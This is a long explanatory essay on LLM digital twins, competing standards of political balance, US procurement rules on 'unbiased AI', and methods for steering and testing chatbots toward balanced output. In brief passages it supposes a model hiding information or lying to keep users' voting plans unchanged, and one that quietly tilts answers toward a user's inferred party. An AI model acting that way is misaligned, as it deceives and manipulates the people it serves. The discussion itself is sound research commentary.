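Both patterns occur in real data. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experiments with the same pool of participants. In an experiment on framing, where two groups see the same choice in different words, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94. But within each group, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation,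 0.26, the average effect on the twins was in the wrong direction.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues name five ways in which the twins departed from the people they represented:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only demographic facts.
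- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew facts that people didn't, and failed to make some common human errors of judgment.

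The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than the rest, because two sets of answers from one model will resemble each other anyway and the full prompt included the demographic facts.

Hyper-rationality also hints at how the twins reach their answers. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins did so strongly in a classic, widely published experiment but not in a new one designed to show the same effect. They were probably drawing on accounts of the classic experiment in the model's training data, so even when they gave the human answer, they seem to have reached it differently from how people do.

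### Why richer personas add little

A persona is the description of the person that the model receives. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why adding to it helps so little by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = question's average + person's general tendency + person's reaction to this question + noise

Suppose the average answer to a proposal for a new tax is 4 out of 7. A person who tends to answer half a point high (+0.5), dislikes this particular tax (−2) and happens to be in a good mood (+0.5) will answer 3.

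To estimate the size of each part, the researchers used questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the questions' averages, 39 percent was noise, 6 percent was general tendencies and 55 percent was reactions to particular questions. The twins captured about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the reactions. The person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent of the reactions, so most of what the twins missed was not random.

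A general description helps only where it bears on the question. In Peng and colleagues' data, twins with no persona explained 0.1 percent of the variation around the averages, compared with 2.2 percent for twins given demographic facts and 4.4 percent for those given the full record. An ordinary regression on the same records explained 9 percent, so the records contained somewhat more information than the model used, although the regression was also fitted to other people's answers to each question. Fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary more, as people's do, but made them match individual reactions less closely.

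Ahn and colleagues also tried giving every person the average of other people's answers. This beat the twins' accuracy in all four datasets they examined, by 1 to 3 points out of 100, and it puts earlier claims in a different light. The developers of the 500-question dataset had reported that twins were about 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction the twins reached 89 percent, and the plain average reached 93. (The average is only available once some people have answered the question, whereas a twin can answer a question nobody has asked yet.)

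Anyone building a twin should therefore collect the person's answers to questions similar to the ones it will be used to predict. For predicting opinions on local taxes, the person's earlier opinions on taxes are more useful than another personality test. Anyone evaluating the twin should ask for the correlation across people for each question and the score from predicting the average answer for everyone.

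### Separating the mind from the voice

Survey answers are numbers, so they don't measure how a twin writes. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested both what a twin says and how it says it, using Chinese social media posts, Telegram messages and dialogue from novels. It divided imitation into six abilities: consistent opinions, memory and logic for content, and vocabulary, tone and sentence structure for style.

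In one version of the test, a model saw a person's earlier messages and picked that person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent, where guessing would give 25. In another version, the models wrote a reply themselves and GPT-5, acting as judge, picked the option that best fitted the person from a set containing that reply and three wrong ones. No model's reply won more than 49 percent of the time. Recognising what someone would say is evidently easier than saying it. (Live tests, in which a model poses as someone in conversation, ask instead whether people are fooled.)

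Averaged over all the tests, models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory, so both mind and voice include easy and hard abilities. A twin may choose the right words and opinions but forget that the person has a sister, or make a joke the person would never make. The ranking is tentative because many test items involve several abilities, and the paper's summary lists sentence structure instead of tone among the weakest.

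Du and colleagues conclude that models remain well below human performance at this task, but their evidence is weak. Three annotators, voting together, identified the right reply in 33 of 50 social media items, and GPT-5 did so in 30. That gap could easily be due to chance. The annotators also worked from the same written history as the model, and a friend of the person would be much harder to match.

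## Deciding what balanced output should mean

Assessors can compare an imitation with the author's own writing, but they have no such reference text for balanced output. Developers therefore have to decide what "balanced" means before they can steer a model toward it or test for it. At least five standards are in use, and an answer can meet one while failing another.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rent increases at 3 percent a year. Suppose also that most studies find that such caps help tenants stay in their homes but reduce home construction.

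| Standard | What the answer has to do | How a poor answer could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stated opinion | Avoid saying whether the city should adopt the cap | It lists four harms and one benefit |
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Be as thorough and helpful as the answer to someone on the other side | Both answers are equally thin |
| Ideological Turing Test | State each side's case as a supporter would | It makes a false claim sound as convincing as its supporters do |
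| Weight in proportion to the evidence | Give both main findings prominence and outlying studies little space | It treats the question as settled, although evidence can't say whether current tenants matter more than future ones |
| Equal approval | Satisfy equal shares of both sides that it represents them fairly | It is too vague for anyone to object |

Withholding an opinion is the easiest standard to check, but a model that meets it can still slant an answer through what it includes and leaves out, as in the earlier example about the speed limit on Mill Road. Even stating a single fact can look like taking a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that the current share is 30 percent, the user may take that as an endorsement of the figure.

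Equal treatment applies to pairs of requests, such as a request for an essay supporting the cap and a request for one opposing it. Anthropic calls this even-handedness and wants Claude to give competing views "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. An assessor can apply this standard without knowing which side is right. But if one side relies on false claims, an equally good essay for that side will mislead its readers.

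The Ideological Turing Test takes its name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Someone passes if their account of a view they reject sounds as if a real supporter wrote it. Under this test, balance depends partly on imitation and carries the same risks. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study drifted toward demographic stereotypes, and a model could similarly describe opponents of rent caps in a way few of them would recognise. People who hold a view are therefore the best judges of whether an account of it passes.

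Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy is the best-known example of proportional weight. Editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources rather than judging the evidence themselves. They then argue about which sources are reliable.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard that developers can measure with a survey. People on each side of a controversial question read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their perspective, knowing that it may include others. The best answer gets the same approval rate from each side, and that rate is as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

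He first rules out two simpler standards, truthfulness alone and leaving people's opinions unchanged. A text can deceive using only true facts. And a model penalised in training for every shift in how users planned to vote might hide information or even lie to stop them from changing their minds, including when they had good reason to.

Suppose a survey on the rent cap compares four answers:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap | Average |
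| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| D | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 70% |

Only B and C have equal approval from both sides, and B wins because its approval is higher than C's. Average approval alone would not distinguish B from A, which fails to satisfy most opponents.

Under strict equality, a developer would choose B over D, even though D has more approval on both sides. That leaves more supporters and more opponents dissatisfied just to close a 10-point gap. A developer could instead choose the answer with the highest approval on its less satisfied side, which would be D with 65 percent. Stray's wording leaves some room for this choice, because he also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and both sides reach 65 percent with D.

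A ten-point gap may not matter in one answer, but if the same side comes out ahead on hundreds of questions, the model has a slant. A reasonable compromise is to accept answers like D and check that the gaps don't mostly favour one side. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because a survey with 100 respondents on each side has a margin of error of about 13 points for the gap and could not reliably distinguish D from an answer with equal approval.

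Stray describes his rule as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but the two can conflict. If nearly all studies reached the same conclusion while the public was evenly split, a Wikipedia editor would give that conclusion most of the space, but equal approval might require a more even division. Someone also has to define the sides. Tenants, landlords and people looking for a home may all want different things from a rent policy, and equal approval is harder to reach among three groups than between two.

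### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer can be completely neutral. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. Language models face technical obstacles too, since their training data and the people who rate their answers have biases. Their output also varies, so a model can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular answer.

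They answer their own objection with the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users get frustrated, and the facts may hint at a position |
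| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and people dispute what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats comparable topics alike | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
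| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users have to compare contradictory answers |

The list is useful because it makes the trade-offs explicit, but it uses the term "neutrality" loosely. Labels, published biases and competition between models leave each answer as slanted as before, and help only the users who read the labels or consult several models. Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites, so a developer can't adopt all eight approaches at once. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing an approach by type of question. A model would answer a question about where to vote directly, refuse a harmful request, and present several views when asked for a political opinion.

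### Settled facts, shifting centres and vague answers

Balance can misrepresent settled facts. If someone asks whether human activity causes climate change, an answer that gives each side one paragraph is misleading. This is known as false balance, and Fisher and colleagues call it "both-sidesism". The usual remedy is to separate facts from values. The model states plainly that human activity causes climate change, then gives a balanced account of the arguments over a carbon tax.

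That works only if someone decides which questions are settled. Fisher and colleagues decided that questions about universal human rights should get direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 69 percent of those questions. Whether that was false balance depends on whether one regards those rights as open to debate.

Maximum equal approval offers little protection against false balance. People who reject climate science may approve only of answers that treat their view as credible, and the rule gives their side as much influence as the other. Stray limits the rule to controversial topics, but a topic can be controversial among the public and settled among scientists.

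The political centre also differs by country and moves over time. An answer about public health insurance that seems moderate in the United States could seem clearly right-wing to many British readers. Fisher and colleagues recommend describing a model's biases separately for different countries and languages. Developers could also repeat approval surveys in each country every few years. But the same question would then get different answers in different countries, which conflicts with uniform neutrality.

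Approval may also reward vagueness. "Rent caps raise difficult questions, and thoughtful people disagree" might win 70 percent approval on both sides and beat answer B. Stray's survey question should prevent some of this, because it asks whether the answer includes the respondent's perspective, and that sentence includes nobody's. But respondents may be lenient toward text that doesn't annoy them. A developer could first apply a form of the Ideological Turing Test, discarding any answer that fails to state each side's main argument in terms that side's supporters accept, and then compare approval only among the rest.

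### What the US government requires of the models it buys

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It contains two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
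- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking is close to giving views weight in proportion to the evidence, and ideological neutrality is close to stating no opinion. Neither principle requires the approval of both sides. Under the exception for visible judgments, vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results. The order therefore allows some slant if the vendor discloses it, much like Fisher and colleagues' system transparency. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the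 agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

In December, the White House budget office followed with Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gives agencies guidance. It repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report output that violates the principles. They can also ask for details such as system prompts and the results of tests with paired political prompts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

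Agencies have since turned the principles into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's letter of the same name (2026), issued in May, has the most testable definition. Unless a user requests a perspective, the model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Vendors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct any systematic bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. Read literally, though, the ban on disfavouring any "viewpoint" conflicts with truth-seeking, since stating that the Earth is round disfavours the view that it is flat.

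The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, tightened its requirements and then loosened them. Its March 2026 draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

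The final clause, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the principles. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time. The clause is agency policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

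The executive order itself still applies. In a 20 October memo, the Pentagon told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vendor selling the same model to several agencies may therefore have to meet different definitions of neutrality.

### Criticism from both directions

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that the order isn't neutral because it rules out left-leaning views but not right-leaning ones. In an article carried by Jewish World Review, he adds that imposing such a view on private companies' models could violate the First Amendment, depending on how the government does it. The order's text supports his first point, since it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts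 it objects to and names no equivalent from the right. Brookings, in *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, also raises the question of whether the order invites discrimination.

Some conservatives think the order is too weak. The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025) wanted it to name disparate impact, the legal theory that a policy can be discriminatory because its results are unequal, even if no one intended them to be. The group argues that without an explicit ban, developers can keep adjusting models to produce equal outcomes and present this as a technical matter. The free-market R Street Institute, in *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem*, calls neutrality a worthy goal but objects that it doesn't translate into rules a government can easily enforce.

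GSA's retreat partly supports this. Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted it with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose output they dislike.

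An article in the conservative magazine City Journal defends the order but concedes that every AI company has to build its models on some set of values. It argues that companies may choose whichever values they like, and the government may choose what to buy. That is a reasonable argument for letting the government choose as a customer, but it means the government's preferred values are also a choice rather than a neutral standard.

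## Steering a model toward balanced output

Once developers have chosen a standard of balance, they can pursue it mostly with the tools that change style, such as the system prompt. A model can also rewrite the finished text to remove loaded wording.

### Instructions in the system prompt

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test for most viewpoints. Anthropic put instructions to this effect in Claude's system prompt. The company published these guidelines under political pressure. According to Fortune (2025), the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, had accused it of pushing liberal ideology.

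Later prompts were more specific. In July 2026, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (2026) treated a request for a persuasive essay as a request for "the best case its defenders would make", and told Claude to end such essays with opposing views. It also allowed Claude to refuse to give a one-word answer on a contested issue. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), from September, used the same wording.

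On 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added rules about politicians and parties to the Opus 5 prompt. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the candidate's record and positions without adding arguments from supporters or critics. If the user asks whether the candidate is right, Claude should give the relevant arguments in full, then summarize the strongest opposing arguments in a few sentences. A version from 9 November adds rules for helping users decide how to vote. Claude may name a candidate who fits the views a user has described, but it may not name a party or fill out a ballot.

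Under these rules, Claude still chooses which parts of a candidate's record to mention. A single answer can also look lopsided, because it presents one side of an argument in full and the other in a few sentences. The approach is balanced if a user who asks for the opposite case gets the same treatment.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default, to explore any topic from any perspective, and to promote no agenda. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour along with proposed rules, but it says these studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives.

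OpenAI and Anthropic both treat balance as a default that can be changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which users can override. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the published prompts do not apply to the API, the interface those businesses use. A company that builds a product on either model therefore has to write and test its own instructions.

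Evidence on how well such instructions work is mixed. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can make "a substantial difference" but is not foolproof. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's public prompt, and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether its responses to opposing requests were equally helpful and equally favourable in sentiment.

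| Model | Consistent helpfulness | Consistent sentiment | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 without the prompt | 64.3% | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| Opus 4.7 with the prompt | 52.4% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| A model trained for consistency | 95.1% | 61.5% | 78.3% |

The prompt made the sentiment more even, but many answers went from fully to partially helpful, and helpfulness became less consistent. The average showed none of these changes.

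A prompt can also change a model's answers without making the model fairer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), reminding models that they were taking a political test moved most runs slightly toward the centre, an effect the researchers attribute to the framing of the task. Telling models to accept each statement's premise shifted all 12 model variants in the same direction on the test's social axis, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Developers who test a balance prompt should therefore also test a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention balance.

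### Rewarding written traits

Anthropic also uses character training, a form of reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards to answers that better match a set of written traits. One trait is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), this training builds even-handedness into the model, and the system prompt reinforces it.

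Character training changes the weights, so it should have an effect even without a system prompt. The best available evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without a system prompt, while Mythos 5 scored 94.9 percent. Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer political requests (2.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent). The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from character training.

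Traits can conflict with other instructions. One trait has Claude avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda, while the system prompt has it argue for nearly any position on request. Whether a campaign essay is acceptable then depends on the meaning of "unduly", which is in effect set by the scoring system during training. If the scoring system is slanted, training can pass the slant on to the model. The scoring system can also reward answers that only look balanced, for example because they contain "however" or avoid saying anything definite. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and regularly revises the traits.

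### Training on balanced answers

A developer can instead fine-tune the model on examples of balanced answers. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses two answers to each request, a preferred one and a rejected one, and needs no separate scoring system. If *b* is a balanced answer and *s* a slanted one, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(p(b) / p₀(b)) − log(p(s) / p₀(s))])

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training triples the probability of the balanced answer relative to the slanted one, the loss drops to 0.29. The formula uses only the probabilities of the two answers, so training can reduce the loss without erasing anything the model has learned about partisan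 writing.

Balanced answers are hard to write, and people disagree about which ones qualify. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by training a model only on labelled, slanted answers. The researchers generated 3,240 pairs of political prompts and answered each prompt from one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. During training, the prompt states the answer's position. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model for an answer labelled "UNBIASED", a label absent from the training examples. They hypothesize that a model that has learned to follow the other labels will follow this one too.

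They compare this with training without labels and with training on randomly shuffled labels. The shuffled labels help rule out the possibility that any improvement comes from the extra words in the prompt. Even if the method works as intended, the model has to infer what "unbiased" means from four American political positions. It may aim for the midpoint between them, which Fisher and colleagues argue is itself a political position.

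The consistency training in the table above instead teaches a model to treat opposing requests alike. It scored high on both measures, which the system prompt did not. But outsiders can't retrain Opus 4.7, so the trained model was presumably a different one, and the training may not explain the whole difference in scores.

### Steering activations in many languages

Training a model to be balanced in one language may not make it balanced in another. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides written by the same model in the same language. Factors related to the prompt's language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and factors related to the model accounted for 12 percent.

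In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such differences with activation steering. They evaluated several models in 33 languages using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They then steered two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, each with about 7 billion weights.

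A steering vector from one language may point in the wrong direction in another. The researchers therefore first rotated each language's activations to line up with those for English. They then averaged the difference between neutral and biased activations over all languages and used the result as a single steering vector. (As printed, the paper's formula subtracts this vector, which would push activations away from neutral. The researchers presumably meant to add it.)

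The strength varies from token to token:

γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u)

The uncertainty u is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and 1 when all candidates are equally likely. With two candidates at 90 and 10 percent, u is 0.47, so the steering runs at 53 percent of its maximum. This is meant to correct confident, biased answers most strongly. But a model is often most confident about words with no political content, such as "States" after "United", and the researchers concede that confidence may not reflect ideological certainty.

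A classifier scored each answer from −10 (strongly left or libertarian) to 10 (strongly right or authoritarian). The scores below, apparently for DeepSeek, are averages over 62 statements.

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

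After steering, the average distance from zero fell from 0.92 to 0.31 across the 32 languages with published scores. The number of languages whose scores differed from zero by more than chance would explain fell from 14 to seven. The gap between English and Zulu shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3.

This is a large effect, but the answers may not have become more neutral. Scores shrank by 56 to 69 percent in every language, even those that started close to zero, as we would expect if steering made all answers milder or vaguer. The scoring doesn't distinguish vagueness from balance, because it multiplies 5 (for "agree") or 10 (for "strongly agree") by the classifier's confidence, so an answer that is harder to classify gets a score closer to zero. The researchers checked the quality of the answers only with automatic measures of length, coherence and variety of vocabulary.

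The single score also combines both axes, so left-wing economic answers and authoritarian social ones can cancel out. The alignment uses English as its reference, which Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge may carry an English-centred bias into the other languages. Making a model answer alike in Zulu and English is useful for consistency, but the Zulu answers are balanced only if the English ones are and if Zulu speakers place the political centre where English speakers do.

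### What instruction tuning changes inside a model

Balanced output from any of these methods doesn't show what has happened to the model's knowledge of partisan positions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined this by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, argues that training taught the model to write in a balanced, formal and explanatory register but left its partisan structure intact.

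In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the tuned model. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a simple classifier at layer 18 of 32 ranked them correctly about 93 percent of the time. Multiplying a text's activations by this direction gives a score that is positive for Republican-sounding text and negative for Democratic-sounding text.

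The new study ran 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", through both the base model and the tuned model. The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the tuned model. The base model continued the Medicare sentence with a claim that the policy would be a disaster, and wrote about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The tuned model described the policy neutrally and listed the foundation's positions.

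To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used a network that splits activations into 32,768 features, 64 of which are active at a time. Five of the features corresponded to recognisable partisan content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these five were active on some of the 84 sentences in the base model, but none was active on any of them in the tuned model. The tuned model also used fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706.

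The tuned model's scores averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although its texts showed no such lean. About two thirds of that is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of what the active features added came from one that responds to numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most. A style that Republicans happened to use more had raised the score, so assessors should be careful with any slant detector trained on one kind of text.

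Tam then steered both versions on 12 sentences, using six directions (the full partisan direction, two policy features and three register features) at five strengths, including zero. This produced 360 texts per model. The policy features shifted the base model's output, but the tuned model kept writing in its balanced manner. The table summarises how the two completed a sentence about diversity (DEI) programmes in the federal government.

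| Feature added | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on Biden | The programmes are "a joke" and are really about race | They aim for a workplace that respects employees' differences |
| Progressive advocacy | They are "a moral imperative" and a strategic necessity | They address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups |

Tam's experiment shows that the tuned model is much harder to steer, but Tam goes too far in concluding that training severed the connection between the partisan features and the text. Some connection must remain, because in the earlier work, steering the same tuned model along the full partisan direction reversed its stance on some questions. The results may differ because the policy features, at the highest strength, moved the partisan score by less than 1.5 points, whereas the full direction moved it by 12.

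The tuned model's answers in the table also differ in slant. The second assumes that systemic barriers exist, which many opponents of these programmes dispute. Tam notes a subtle shift in framing but counts both answers as non-partisan. The paper illustrates the results with examples but reports no blind rating of how slanted the 360 texts were.

It also reports that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, and presents this as evidence that the internal structure still responds. But adding the same vector to any activations changes the score by the same amount, so the equal shift is not evidence of this. The comparison also doesn't show that the partisan structure survived training unchanged, because Tam derived the direction from the tuned model only and warns that the base model's scores on it may not have a partisan meaning. A second classifier trained on the base model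 would help settle this.

The findings may not apply to current chatbots, because they come from one small 2024 model whose post-training used supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Character training might change a model more deeply. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because their developers don't release the weights.

If Tam is right that training mostly hides partisan structure, that structure could also resurface without steering. Tam suggests that a model might infer a user's party during a long conversation and gradually tilt its answers to match, but did not test this. In its October prompt, Anthropic addresses the same risk by instructing Claude to take a user's party or ideology as context and to treat all users the same way.

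### Rewriting loaded text

In a rewriting pass, a model receives a draft with instructions to replace loaded words and remove unsupported judgments. This works on any text, including one written by a person. This invented example first changes the wording and then the selection of facts.

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Loaded | The district's heavy-handed phone ban has been a fiasco. Officials squandered $90,000 on lockers, test scores refused to budge, and a dozen desperate parents could not even reach their own children. |
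| Neutral wording | The district banned phones in its schools. Officials spent $90,000 on lockers, test scores did not change, and a dozen parents could not reach their children. |
| Neutral wording, wider selection | The district banned phones in its schools and spent $90,000 on lockers. Test scores did not change. Teachers reported 18 disruptions a week, down from 30. A dozen parents could not reach their children, and 61 percent of parents supported the ban in a district survey. |

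The second version contains no loaded words, yet every fact after the first sentence counts against the ban. It may persuade more readers than the first, because its wording doesn't reveal that the writer has taken a side. The third version adds two facts missing from the draft. A model given only the draft can't supply them, and may make something up if instructed to add balance.

The best-known test of neutral rewriting, *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024), tested how well models could detect and correct biased edits when given Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models detected bias with only 64 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Some flagged too many edits and others too few. They did better at rewriting, where they removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. But they also made many changes that the editors had not, some unrelated to neutrality.

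Crowd workers nevertheless rated the models' versions as more neutral than the editors' in 70 percent of cases, and as more fluent in 61 percent. The extra changes may not bother readers who want a neutral text, but they make more work for editors, who have to check each one for errors and lost evidence. The models in this test are now old, and newer ones probably follow such a policy more closely.

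Better models would still struggle with some disputes where no neutral term exists because each side regards the other's usual word as loaded. Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral terminology only "where possible". When it isn't possible, the rewriting model can give both terms and say who uses them. To identify missing facts, the model needs the source documents as well as the draft. It should list the relevant facts that the draft leaves out, let a person decide which to add, and only then change the wording.

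## Testing whether a model's output is balanced

To test a model for balance, testers send it political requests and have the answers scored. The result depends on the model, but also on how they word the requests, who scores the answers, and whether they test the same product the public uses.

### Choices in designing a test

The simplest option is a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers there used a quiz from the 2022 Danish election, which matches voters with candidates, and placed popular chatbots at or left of the centre. Questionnaires are easy to run and score, but few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of statements. They ask for explanations, arguments and drafts, and a model that picks "agree" in a quiz may still write a balanced essay.

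Records of real use can show which requests are realistic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share reached about 10 percent on Election Day. People were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, so a test that covers only famous candidates leaves out the contests where advice may matter most.

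A tester can score each answer by itself or compare a model's answers to two opposing requests. Only the first method requires the tester to have an idea of what a balanced answer would contain.

Human graders are slow and often disagree. A model can grade thousands of answers in a few hours, but it may share the slant of the model it is grading.

Most testers send their requests through an API because automating a chat window is difficult. But the API leaves out the chat product's system prompt, search tools and memory. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adding publicly circulated system prompts did not reliably close the gap. The questions covered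 general knowledge, social bias and flattery, not politics, but there is no obvious reason political answers would transfer better. Companies also update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a result may soon be outdated.

Even a test of the chat product can miss the effect of earlier conversations if it uses a new account, because ChatGPT can draw on a regular user's history and a new account has none.

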